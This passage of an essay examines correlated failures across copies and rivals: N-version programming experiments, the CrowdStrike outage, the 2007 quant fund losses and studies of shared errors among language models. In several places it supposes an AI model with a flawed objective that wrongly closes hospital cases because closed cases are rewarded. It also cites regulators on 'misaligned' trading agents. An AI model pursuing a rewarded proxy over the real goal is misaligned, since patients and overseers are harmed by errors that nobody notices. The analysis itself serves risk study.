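Worf and Arny's experiment is probably the most useful precedent. They changed only the suspect component and exposed both groups to the same disease. Giving several AI models the same incomplete files is a similar test, and Hooker's 1963 result shows that such a test can mislead if the trigger is missing.

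Critics object that the farming analogy proves little by itself, and the two cases do differ in important ways. A fungus evolves, and a vast area of identical plants favours any strain that can attack them, so uniformity can help produce the strain that destroys the crop. A form with a missing page doesn't adapt to the AI model that reads it, although attackers do have more to gain from finding a weakness in a popular model. The results from Yunnan are also a poor guide to the benefit of mixing AI models, because resistant rice protects its neighbours by stopping spores, whereas a shared flaw doesn't spread from copy to copy.

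The blight took about six months to move from Florida to Minnesota, and replacing the seed took two seasons. A developer can change a model for every customer in a day, so a new flaw and its correction can both spread much faster. But somebody has to notice the flaw before it can be corrected, and a wrongly closed file has no visible sign like the dying corn Specht could see by walking into a field.

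## Shared software and programs that failed on the same inputs

Software researchers can make many more comparisons than Worf and Arny could with a few plots of corn. They can have many people write the same program separately, run every version on identical inputs and count how often the versions fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson did this in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

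Supporters of N-version programming, the voting scheme that Eckhardt and Lee analysed, assumed that the versions would fail independently. To test this, Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students each write their own version of part of a simple anti-missile system. Nine were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and they were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

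Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared the answers with those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

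Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the failure rates of the individual programs. If the programs fail independently, then for any one input:

Chance that none fails: P₀ = (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p₂₇)

Chance that exactly one fails: P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1−p₁) + p₂/(1−p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1−p₂₇)]

Chance that two or more fail: 1 − P₀ − P₁

If the programs had failed independently at the rates seen in the experiment, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs. The standard deviation of the expected number is about 11, so the excess was about 100 standard deviations. An excess of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

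The calculation treats every input as equally hard for a given program. Eckhardt and Lee would have predicted this result if some inputs are hard for everyone, so it doesn't mean that the students copied from one another. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this gives the same answer, but the programs compared numbers to a limited precision, so borderline cases came out wrong. Another task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

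Programs with the same mistake did not always fail together. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that had it, but two or more of those programs failed together because of it on only eight inputs. With the straight-line mistake, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. Programs could also fail together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines why. Finding out whether one program can act as a check on another therefore requires running both on the same inputs, because comparing their code is a poor guide.

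### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had helped invent N-version programming, and three former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis and colleagues argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at UCLA, they had removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them, and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had counted faults, whereas independence concerns failures, and had not tested for independence. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room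 to differ. The UCLA experiments had also used students, and any failure rates they reported were higher than Knight and Leveson's. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a program by a participant with more than ten years of professional experience failed on some of the same inputs as one by a student with none.

The best answer to the criticism was a replication led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Teams from four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to the one the critics favoured, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, the study reached the same conclusion as theirs.

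Mark Joseph, also from UCLA, raised a stronger objection, that a vote produces a wrong result only if most of the programs make the same error, since programs that err in different ways will disagree. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Who is right depends on whether there is something safe to do when the programs disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, because the crew had backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turned red when the programs disagreed. A hospital could similarly send a file to a person whenever two AI models disagree about it. Joseph's objection made no difference in the experiment itself, because every output was either true or false, so two programs that got the same output wrong gave the same wrong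 answer.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and by their own figures voting still helped a good deal. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a vote of three failed on about 40. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed on about one. The difference matters most in aviation, where US regulators in practice wanted critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the subject debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), and Lyu had been one of Knight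 and Leveson's original critics.

### The same task, forty years later

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one, but AI has removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification. Each of 23 AI models from several companies wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests.

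| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the experiment | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million inputs, vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

The programs written by AI failed less often than the students' programs but gained less from voting. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. The other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program did, so voting did not help them. Changing the programming language made little difference. Shape of Code counts between 424 and 426 joint failures among the programs in each language and only 429 across all three languages, so nearly all of them must have occurred on the same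 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* comes closer than the evidence above to isolating the effect of using one model. It used twelve models and 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of completely correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, the improvement was less than 30% of what independent failures would have allowed. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

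### Mistakes in the specification

Several students separately made the straight-line mistake. If the mistake had instead been in the specification, as a rule that three points lie on a line only if the angle is zero, every careful student would have written a faulty program, and so would whoever wrote the gold program. All 28 programs would have agreed, so the experiment would have recorded no failures from that error.

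Knight and Leveson thought their specification was sound. They had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities, and they blamed none of the common faults on it. Ron and colleagues gave AI agents the same document and traced most of the errors to places where it was hard or ambiguous. The two findings may be compatible, because Knight and Leveson's students could email questions, and if a question revealed a general flaw, the researchers sent the answer to everyone. The agents received the document, 15 worked examples, a function for comparing numbers and a short instruction.

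A training objective does for an AI model what a specification does for a program, so rival developers that all reward closed cases are like separate teams working from the same wrong specification. The better each developer does its job, the more closely the models will agree on the wrong answer, and a hospital that consults two of them will be reassured when they agree. Knight and Leveson had already warned about a version of this problem in some engineers' proposal to test safety-critical programs by running two versions and assuming that the output was correct whenever they agreed.

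### An update that crashed 8.5 million computers

Customers of one software supplier run copies of the same program, just as institutions can run copies of the same AI model. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, crashed Windows computers around the world.

CrowdStrike's product has a main program, the sensor, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack. The company also sends out configuration files that set what the sensor looks for. The sensor runs in the core of Windows, so a serious error in it can crash the whole computer.

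CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in the number of input fields. In February 2024 the company released a version of the sensor with a new type of detection rule. The rule's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm as long as each rule had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st field. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, which did not exist, and Windows crashed.

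A simple check that the sensor was not reading past the end of its list would have prevented the crash, but nobody had included one. CrowdStrike had run 12 automated test cases and a stress test, had sent out earlier rules without trouble, and used a separate program to validate every new file. But the test cases and the earlier rules all had a wildcard in the 21st field, and the validator was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. None of these checks covered a rule that needed a 21st value the sensor did not supply, so repeating the tests would not have exposed the problem.

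According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to businesses that run critical services, such as airlines.

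Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the fix as starting the machine in safe mode, a restricted way of running Windows, and deleting the file. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version without anyone visiting a machine, but withdrawing it doesn't reopen the cases that the model has already closed.

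CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not release configuration files in stages. After the failure, the company began sending them to a small group first and then to larger and larger groups, pausing each time to check for problems. If the faulty file had gone first to 1% of the 8.5 million machines and been stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

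CrowdStrike had, however, released the miscount in stages, as part of the February version of the sensor. Every stage went smoothly because no rule yet used the 21st field. Staged release catches a flaw that causes visible trouble soon after release, but it can miss one whose trigger comes months later. It also protects customers only if it covers everything that can change the system's behaviour. A developer's default instructions to an AI model are much like CrowdStrike's configuration files, because changing them can alter what every copy does without changing the model's version number.

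### Whether uniform software is more dangerous

Mac and Linux computers did not crash that day, which fits a warning from two decades earlier. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a security risk, because an attacker who found one weakness could use it almost everywhere. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* reports that they feared "massive, cascading failures" and advised society to depend less on a single operating system.

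One of them, Schneier, later had doubts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he concedes that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. Even the Storm worm, a particularly virulent piece of malware, reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Schneier adds that diversity is expensive, because a company that runs two systems needs experts in both, and that two systems are little better than one compared with the hundreds of varieties of potato in South America.

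Birman and Schneider (2009) went further in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, arguing that uniformity can be part of a good defence. (Fred Schneider of Cornell University is a different person from Bruce Schneier of the 2003 report.) The argument came from a 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) explains the reasoning in more detail.

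Many attacks exploit mistakes in how a computer is configured. Uniformity helps against these because experts can design one configuration carefully and lock it, whereas among thousands of differently configured machines, some will almost certainly have a mistake. Uniformity makes things worse when an attacker exploits an error in the software itself, because the same attack works on every machine. Diversity can also help an attacker, since computers on an office network usually trust one another and breaking into the weakest may be enough to reach the rest.

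Birman and Schneider therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead, but to add "artificial diversity". Each computer would randomise details such as where a program keeps its data in memory, so an attack would probably crash the program instead of taking it over. Windows Vista already did this for the operating system. The method changes how a program is stored but not what it computes, so it offers no protection if the program has the wrong purpose. Their advice also depended on configuration attacks being the most common kind, which the workshop had no data to confirm.

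On the evidence since then, I would not call either side the winner across the board, but the kinds of fault do separate.

CrowdStrike's update was an error in a shared component, and it supports Geer and colleagues' argument, even though no attacker was involved and the component was not Windows itself. A customer could not have prevented the failure through careful configuration, but a second operating system would have kept some of its machines running. Storm reached a small share of computers, which supports the critics' view of worms. Birman and Schneider's reasoning about mistakes that customers make themselves is persuasive, but there is still too little data to confirm it.

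A flawed objective in an AI model is an error in a shared component, the kind of error for which uniformity does the most harm. The instructions each hospital writes for its own copy are more like configuration. For these, one template written by experts may well be safer than hundreds written by busy administrators, provided somebody checks it.

### Outages in the same week

Failures that happen close together can have separate causes. Several large organisations had technical problems within a week in November 2026, and Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report what each said about them in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November. On 13 November, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays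 on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had problems on 17 November.

The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked, and the companies said they had no evidence of a link. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

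Knight and Leveson could show that 1,255 joint failures were too many to be coincidence because they knew how often each program failed. To judge the November outages the same way, an analyst would need to know how often large systems fail in an ordinary week, including the small failures that reporters ignore when nobody is looking for a pattern.

There may have been an indirect connection in one case. AI tools had recently found serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and organisations were rushing to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this work had caused the NSA's outage, though the agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance. If many organisations rush to change their systems in the same month, several may break for different reasons. Their systems would not need to share a flaw for this to happen, and replacing a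 common supplier would not remove the pressure to make changes quickly.

### Crashes and wrong answers

CrowdStrike could withdraw its file within 78 minutes because the crashes of millions of computers were easy to notice. Most of the failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment would have been much harder to notice. A program with the cosine mistake kept running and returned its answers in the usual format, and the researchers knew that some were wrong only because they could compare them with the gold program's answers.

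Institutions that use AI models rarely have a gold program, and staged release is a weaker safeguard without one. Suppose the developer of the case-handling model first sends a new version to 1% of hospitals and watches for trouble. No computers crash, and those hospitals start closing cases faster. The engineers would probably take that as a reason to release the new version to the rest.

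## Financial institutions that followed the same strategies

In the second week of August 2007, some of the world's most successful hedge funds reported record losses. Almost all of them used quantitative models to choose shares. Separate firms ran these funds and kept their methods secret, but many of the funds had probably ended up with very similar positions.

### Three days of losses and a rebound

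Most of the worst-hit funds were market neutral. They bought shares that their models favoured and sold an equal value of other shares short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. If the whole market falls, the gain on the shares sold short roughly offsets the loss on the shares bought, so the fund should lose little.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' trades. Instead they simulated a simple strategy of the same family, which each day buys the previous day's losers and sells short its winners. With N shares in the market, the holding in share i depends on how yesterday's return on that share, Rᵢ, compared with the average return, Rₘ:

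Holding in share i = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ) / N

The strategy makes money when prices bounce back and loses money when they keep moving the same way. Its losses can therefore be a sign that somebody is selling off a large portfolio, which pushes prices in one direction for hours or days.

| August 2007 | S&P 500 share index | Simulated strategy, 2:1 leverage | Simulated strategy, 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
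| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

At 2:1 leverage, the usual limit under US rules, the three bad days produced a loss of 6.85%. Real funds reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Moves that extreme should almost never happen, so it is more likely that the risk models were wrong.

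Leverage here means the total value of a fund's positions, bought and short, divided by its own capital. Suppose a fund has £25 million of capital, holds £100 million of shares and has sold another £100 million short, so its leverage is 8:1. If the shares it holds fall by 2% and those it has shorted rise by 2%, it loses £4 million, or 16% of its capital. To get back to 8:1, it has to close about £32 million of its positions, selling shares that have just fallen and buying back those that have just risen. This moves both sets of prices further against it. Any other fund with the same positions then loses money too, and may also have to close some of them.

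Khandani and Lo think a large fund or a bank's trading desk probably needed cash quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgage-related investments, and sold its shares because they were easy to sell. In their account, similar funds then lost money and cut their own positions, which was "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". By Friday the selling had ended, and prices recovered much of their losses. In the simulation, a fund with 8:1 leverage that kept its positions all week would have lost about 5.5%, while one that closed them all on Thursday evening would have lost about 24%. The rebound is the best evidence for this explanation, because prices would probably not have recovered so soon if news had changed what the shares were worth.

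In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of about 805 million trades to date the selling more precisely. They found signs that it began in July. A short burst followed from 10:45 to 11:30 am on 1 August, and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 pm. From 8 August, traders who normally buy when others want to sell put less money at risk, so there was less buying to support prices.

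### How the funds came to resemble one another

The funds could arrive at similar strategies without copying one another. Khandani and Lo point out that they built their models from the same patterns in the same historical data, and that many used risk software from the same few vendors. Competition then made the funds more fragile. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, so a fund would have had to raise its leverage from 2:1 to nearly 8:1 to keep earning what it had earned in 1998.

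They also ran the strategy through August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management ran into trouble, and reported no sign of stress. They took the difference as evidence that by 2007 trouble could pass more easily from one market to another. The contrast is a little less clear than they suggest, because their daily figures show the strategy losing 1.62% on 31 August 1998 and gaining 6.59% the next day.

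All this evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo call their conclusions tentative. In 2007 they believed that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even those directly involved might not have seen the wider picture. Each fund's managers knew their own positions but could not see how far these overlapped with everybody else's. Khandani and Lo quote an analyst, Rothman, who wrote that risk models had not allowed for quantitative managers "becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion". Data from calm years would not have helped much, because correlation that appears only in rare conditions barely shows up in them.

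### Two banks and two assets

A precaution that lowers one firm's risk of failure can raise the risk that many firms fail together. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) modelled this in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* with banks that divide their money among risky assets. A bank fails if its total loss is larger than it can bear. Each bank can lower its own chance of failure by spreading its money over several assets, but if all banks spread their money the same way, they hold the same portfolio and fail together.

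Suppose there are two assets, A and B. In any year, each has a 10% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 2% chance of becoming worthless, independently of the other. Two banks each have £100 million invested, and a bank fails if it loses more than £25 million.

If one bank holds only A and the other only B, either kind of loss is enough to make a bank fail. Each bank therefore fails 12% of the time, and the chance that both fail is 0.12², or 1.44%.

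Now suppose both banks put half their money into each asset. A 40% loss on one asset costs them £20 million each, which they survive. They fail only if at least one asset becomes worthless or both lose 40%:

Chance of failure = (1 − 0.98²) + 0.10² = 3.96% + 1% = 4.96%

Each bank has cut its own risk of failure by more than half. But the banks are now identical, so whenever one fails, the other does too. The chance that both fail has risen from 1.44% to 4.96%.

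Whether that is a bad bargain depends on the cost of a joint failure. When the banks hold different assets, exactly one of them fails 21.12% of the time. When they are identical, that never happens. If a single failure costs 1 and a joint failure costs c, then:

Expected cost with different assets = 0.2112 + 0.0144c

Expected cost with identical portfolios = 0.0496c

The two are equal when c is 6, so with these numbers society is better off with identical banks unless losing both is more than six times as bad as losing one. Beale and colleagues studied a regulator who gives extra weight to multiple failures. Extra weight seems right for banks, since a surviving bank can take over a failed one's customers, but the amount is a matter of judgement.

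Banks that all switch to the best available AI model face a similar trade-off.

### What financial authorities have observed

Regulators now worry about this possibility, but the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) noted "still little empirical evidence" that correlations driven by AI affect markets. The board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had also surveyed its members. Few of the 28 responses described any effort to collect data on the subject, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

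The same report cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that links ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and in how much prices vary. This suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT for an outage to affect trading, but it doesn't show that they make the same mistakes when ChatGPT is working.

AI models also seem to have had little freedom to trade so far. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, found little evidence that firms use generative AI for fully autonomous trading. Some firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. Later that month, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such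 as research, but that this could change quickly.

### What they fear

The Financial Stability Board is concerned that institutions could behave alike if they rely on a few pre-trained models with similar features, such as the same objective function (the quantity a model is built to maximise). It suggests that authorities count how many institutions use each widely used model, which would improve on surveys that record only the developer's name. The board separately discusses "misaligned" systems, whose objectives diverge from what their developers or users intended. A widely used model with a flawed objective would raise both concerns, but the board says it can't yet offer specific indicators for misaligned systems.

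Breeden comes closest to making that connection, saying in a speech that AI agents that respond in similar ways to the same trigger could make prices swing more in a crisis, "especially if their objectives drift" from the original goals or from public policy. Breeden raises two possible remedies, which are to include public policy aims in the agents' objectives and to give markets something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models cause a meltdown.

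Both ideas have difficulties. If regulators required every agent to have the same aim, that aim would be another shared component, and a mistake in it would affect every firm. A market-wide stop also needs a suitable trigger. US exchanges now halt trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day. In August 2007, the index rose on the first two days of the quantitative funds' losses and fell by less than 3% on the third, so a stop based only on the index would not have been triggered during the episode.

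The Bank of England has begun to test for such behaviour. Breeden told a parliamentary committee in April that the tests would focus on "herding" that could amplify selloffs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank disputed. As part of this work, the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, runs *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The partners are building a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios, and will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to learn which conditions strengthen or weaken the correlation between the managers' decisions. According to a poster for the project, they will also study amplification under stress and ways to influence the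 agents' behaviour. The project was still under way in June 2026, though other researchers have already published experiments with language-model traders.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, confirm mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that adding agents can't dilute the risk that comes from a shared model. They conclude that regulators must limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring can't remove this risk either. Their numbers are illustrative and do not come from market data. Their strongest result, that monitoring is no use against irreversible harm, depends on the assumption that a reviewer cannot intercept the harmful action in time. Regulators would have to find out whether that is true of a given market or institution.

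### If there had been only one fund

The events of August 2007 resemble the failure of many copies of an AI model in some ways. The funds' rules were sensible for each fund on its own, since a firm that is losing borrowed money ought to reduce its positions. But falling prices triggered the rules across the funds in the same few days.

But the funds also harmed one another directly. If only one of them had existed, it would probably have had an ordinary week, because no similar fund would have sold first. A hospital with a flawed model would wrongly close its files whatever other hospitals did. The two banks in the worked example are a better comparison in this respect, because neither causes the other's failure.

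The size of the 2007 losses is a limited guide to AI failures because price changes spread losses between funds whose portfolios only partly overlapped. Copies of an AI model that handle hospital files have no such link, so their joint failures need not grow in the same way. Those failures may last longer, though, because hardly anyone stands to profit from finding a wrongly closed hospital file. In 2007, traders could make money by spotting underpriced shares, and prices recovered within the week.

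Both mechanisms could operate among AI agents that trade. If copies of one model all sold on the same false signal, prices would fall, giving other funds a sound reason to sell, even funds that used no AI.

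## Whether different language models make the same mistakes

AI companies train their models separately, as the hedge funds of August 2007 built theirs. A hospital and an insurer that buy from different companies might still expect their models to make mistakes on different cases. Researchers test this by giving many models the same questions and comparing the wrong answers. Most of these studies compare different models, not copies of one, so they measure how much protection an institution gains by choosing another supplier.

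### Wrong answers in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. The AI company Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. HELM, run by Stanford University, supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand.

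Two good models agree most of the time because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. A HELM question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree 33% of the time, but they agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, random picking would produce 13% agreement, and the models agreed 42% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would by chance.

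Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Using one to check the other would have caught almost none of these errors.

Kim and colleagues then used regressions to find which pairs of models agree most. On Hugging Face, sharing a company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture (the underlying network design) raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. On the résumés, more accurate models also made more similar errors, but the effect of sharing a company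 was too small to distinguish from zero. Goel and colleagues, using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

This is awkward for buyers, most of whom want the most accurate models. But part of the pattern may come from the tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question for which the answer key lists B but all four models in the study answered D. If the key is wrong, models that give the correct answer will be marked as making the same mistake. The same study compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic, adjusting for each model's tendency to favour certain answer positions. GPT-4.1 still shared more wrong answers with each Claude model than expected by chance, and the excess was statistically significant for two of the three.

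### Marking answers and choosing applicants

Developers often use one model to mark another's answers, because human markers are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using the answers of one accurate model, the judge, as the answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. The overestimate tended to be largest for models from the judge's own company. Judges underestimated models better than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong.

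Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with up to 20 firms. Every firm had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. The simulation measured systemic rejection, which occurs when a person is turned down everywhere they apply. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of systemic rejection would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20 language models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If all the firms used one model and got the same ranking from it, 75% would get none. Using different models therefore prevented most of the systemic rejection that a single model would cause, but far from all of it.

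Some of that 20% may have been unsuited to the job, and an employer would not want rankings to be random. A second simulation was also more favourable to monoculture. It had 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each, so a shared ranking could change who was hired but not how many. The applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when every firm used the same model, because the top-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose among them. Firms did worst with a single shared model and best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. These models were more correlated with each other than randomly selected models, but also more accurate.

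Applying to many firms protects an applicant against rejection by any one of them, but this protection was weaker when the firms shared a model. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one when rankings were random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments are now old. The newest in the résumé test included GPT-4o mini and an October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet. Studies of later models have found the same kind of overlap.

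Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. These models come from three companies, and each was right 91 to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula for the effective number, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller models had a correlation of only 0.20 on the same cases, but they were still worse judges as a group. Their majority vote was right 71% of the time, compared with 93% for the three large models.

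*The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 wrongly agreed about statements more often than expected by chance on all three datasets. In a test of 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Using models from different families therefore reduced the correlation only slightly.

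### Forecasts on Metaculus

Exam questions have answers that a model could have learned, but many institutions want models to forecast events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. At that value, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3). All the events had already been decided, so the models may have seen some outcomes in training. Leaving out the 27% of questions where this seemed likely raised the correlation slightly, to 0.78.

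The figure overstates how much the models share mistakes, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two people who each give the same fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have identical errors on every toss, though neither has made a mistake. Events that nobody could have predicted produce the same kind of correlation in any group of forecasters. Still, the models shared real faults. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" on average, and the best of them had an average squared error of 0.161, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus crowd.

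Spiro then tested whether human forecasters had adopted the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would have said, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, the crowd moved only about 0.2 percentage points towards the models for a gap of ten points between them, which Spiro could not distinguish from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so other people may well defer more to a model.

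The human forecasts already resembled the models' before ChatGPT's launch. On technology questions, for example, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by about 25 percentage points. Across five topics, the correlation between human and model biases was 0.87 before the launch and −0.28 after it, though with so few topics the change could easily be due to chance. Spiro attributes the resemblance to the models learning these biases from human writing. If so, a human reviewer may share some of a model's errors even if they have never used it.

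### How much of the overlap is difficulty

Differences in question difficulty can produce a misleading correlation between errors. Two students who have never met will both tend to miss the hardest questions on an exam, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately written programs likewise tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for question difficulty.

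Suppose two models answer 200 questions, half of them easy and half hard. Each model misses 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones.

| | Questions | Missed by each model | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 100 | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| All, ignoring difficulty | 200 | 60 | 18 | 31 |

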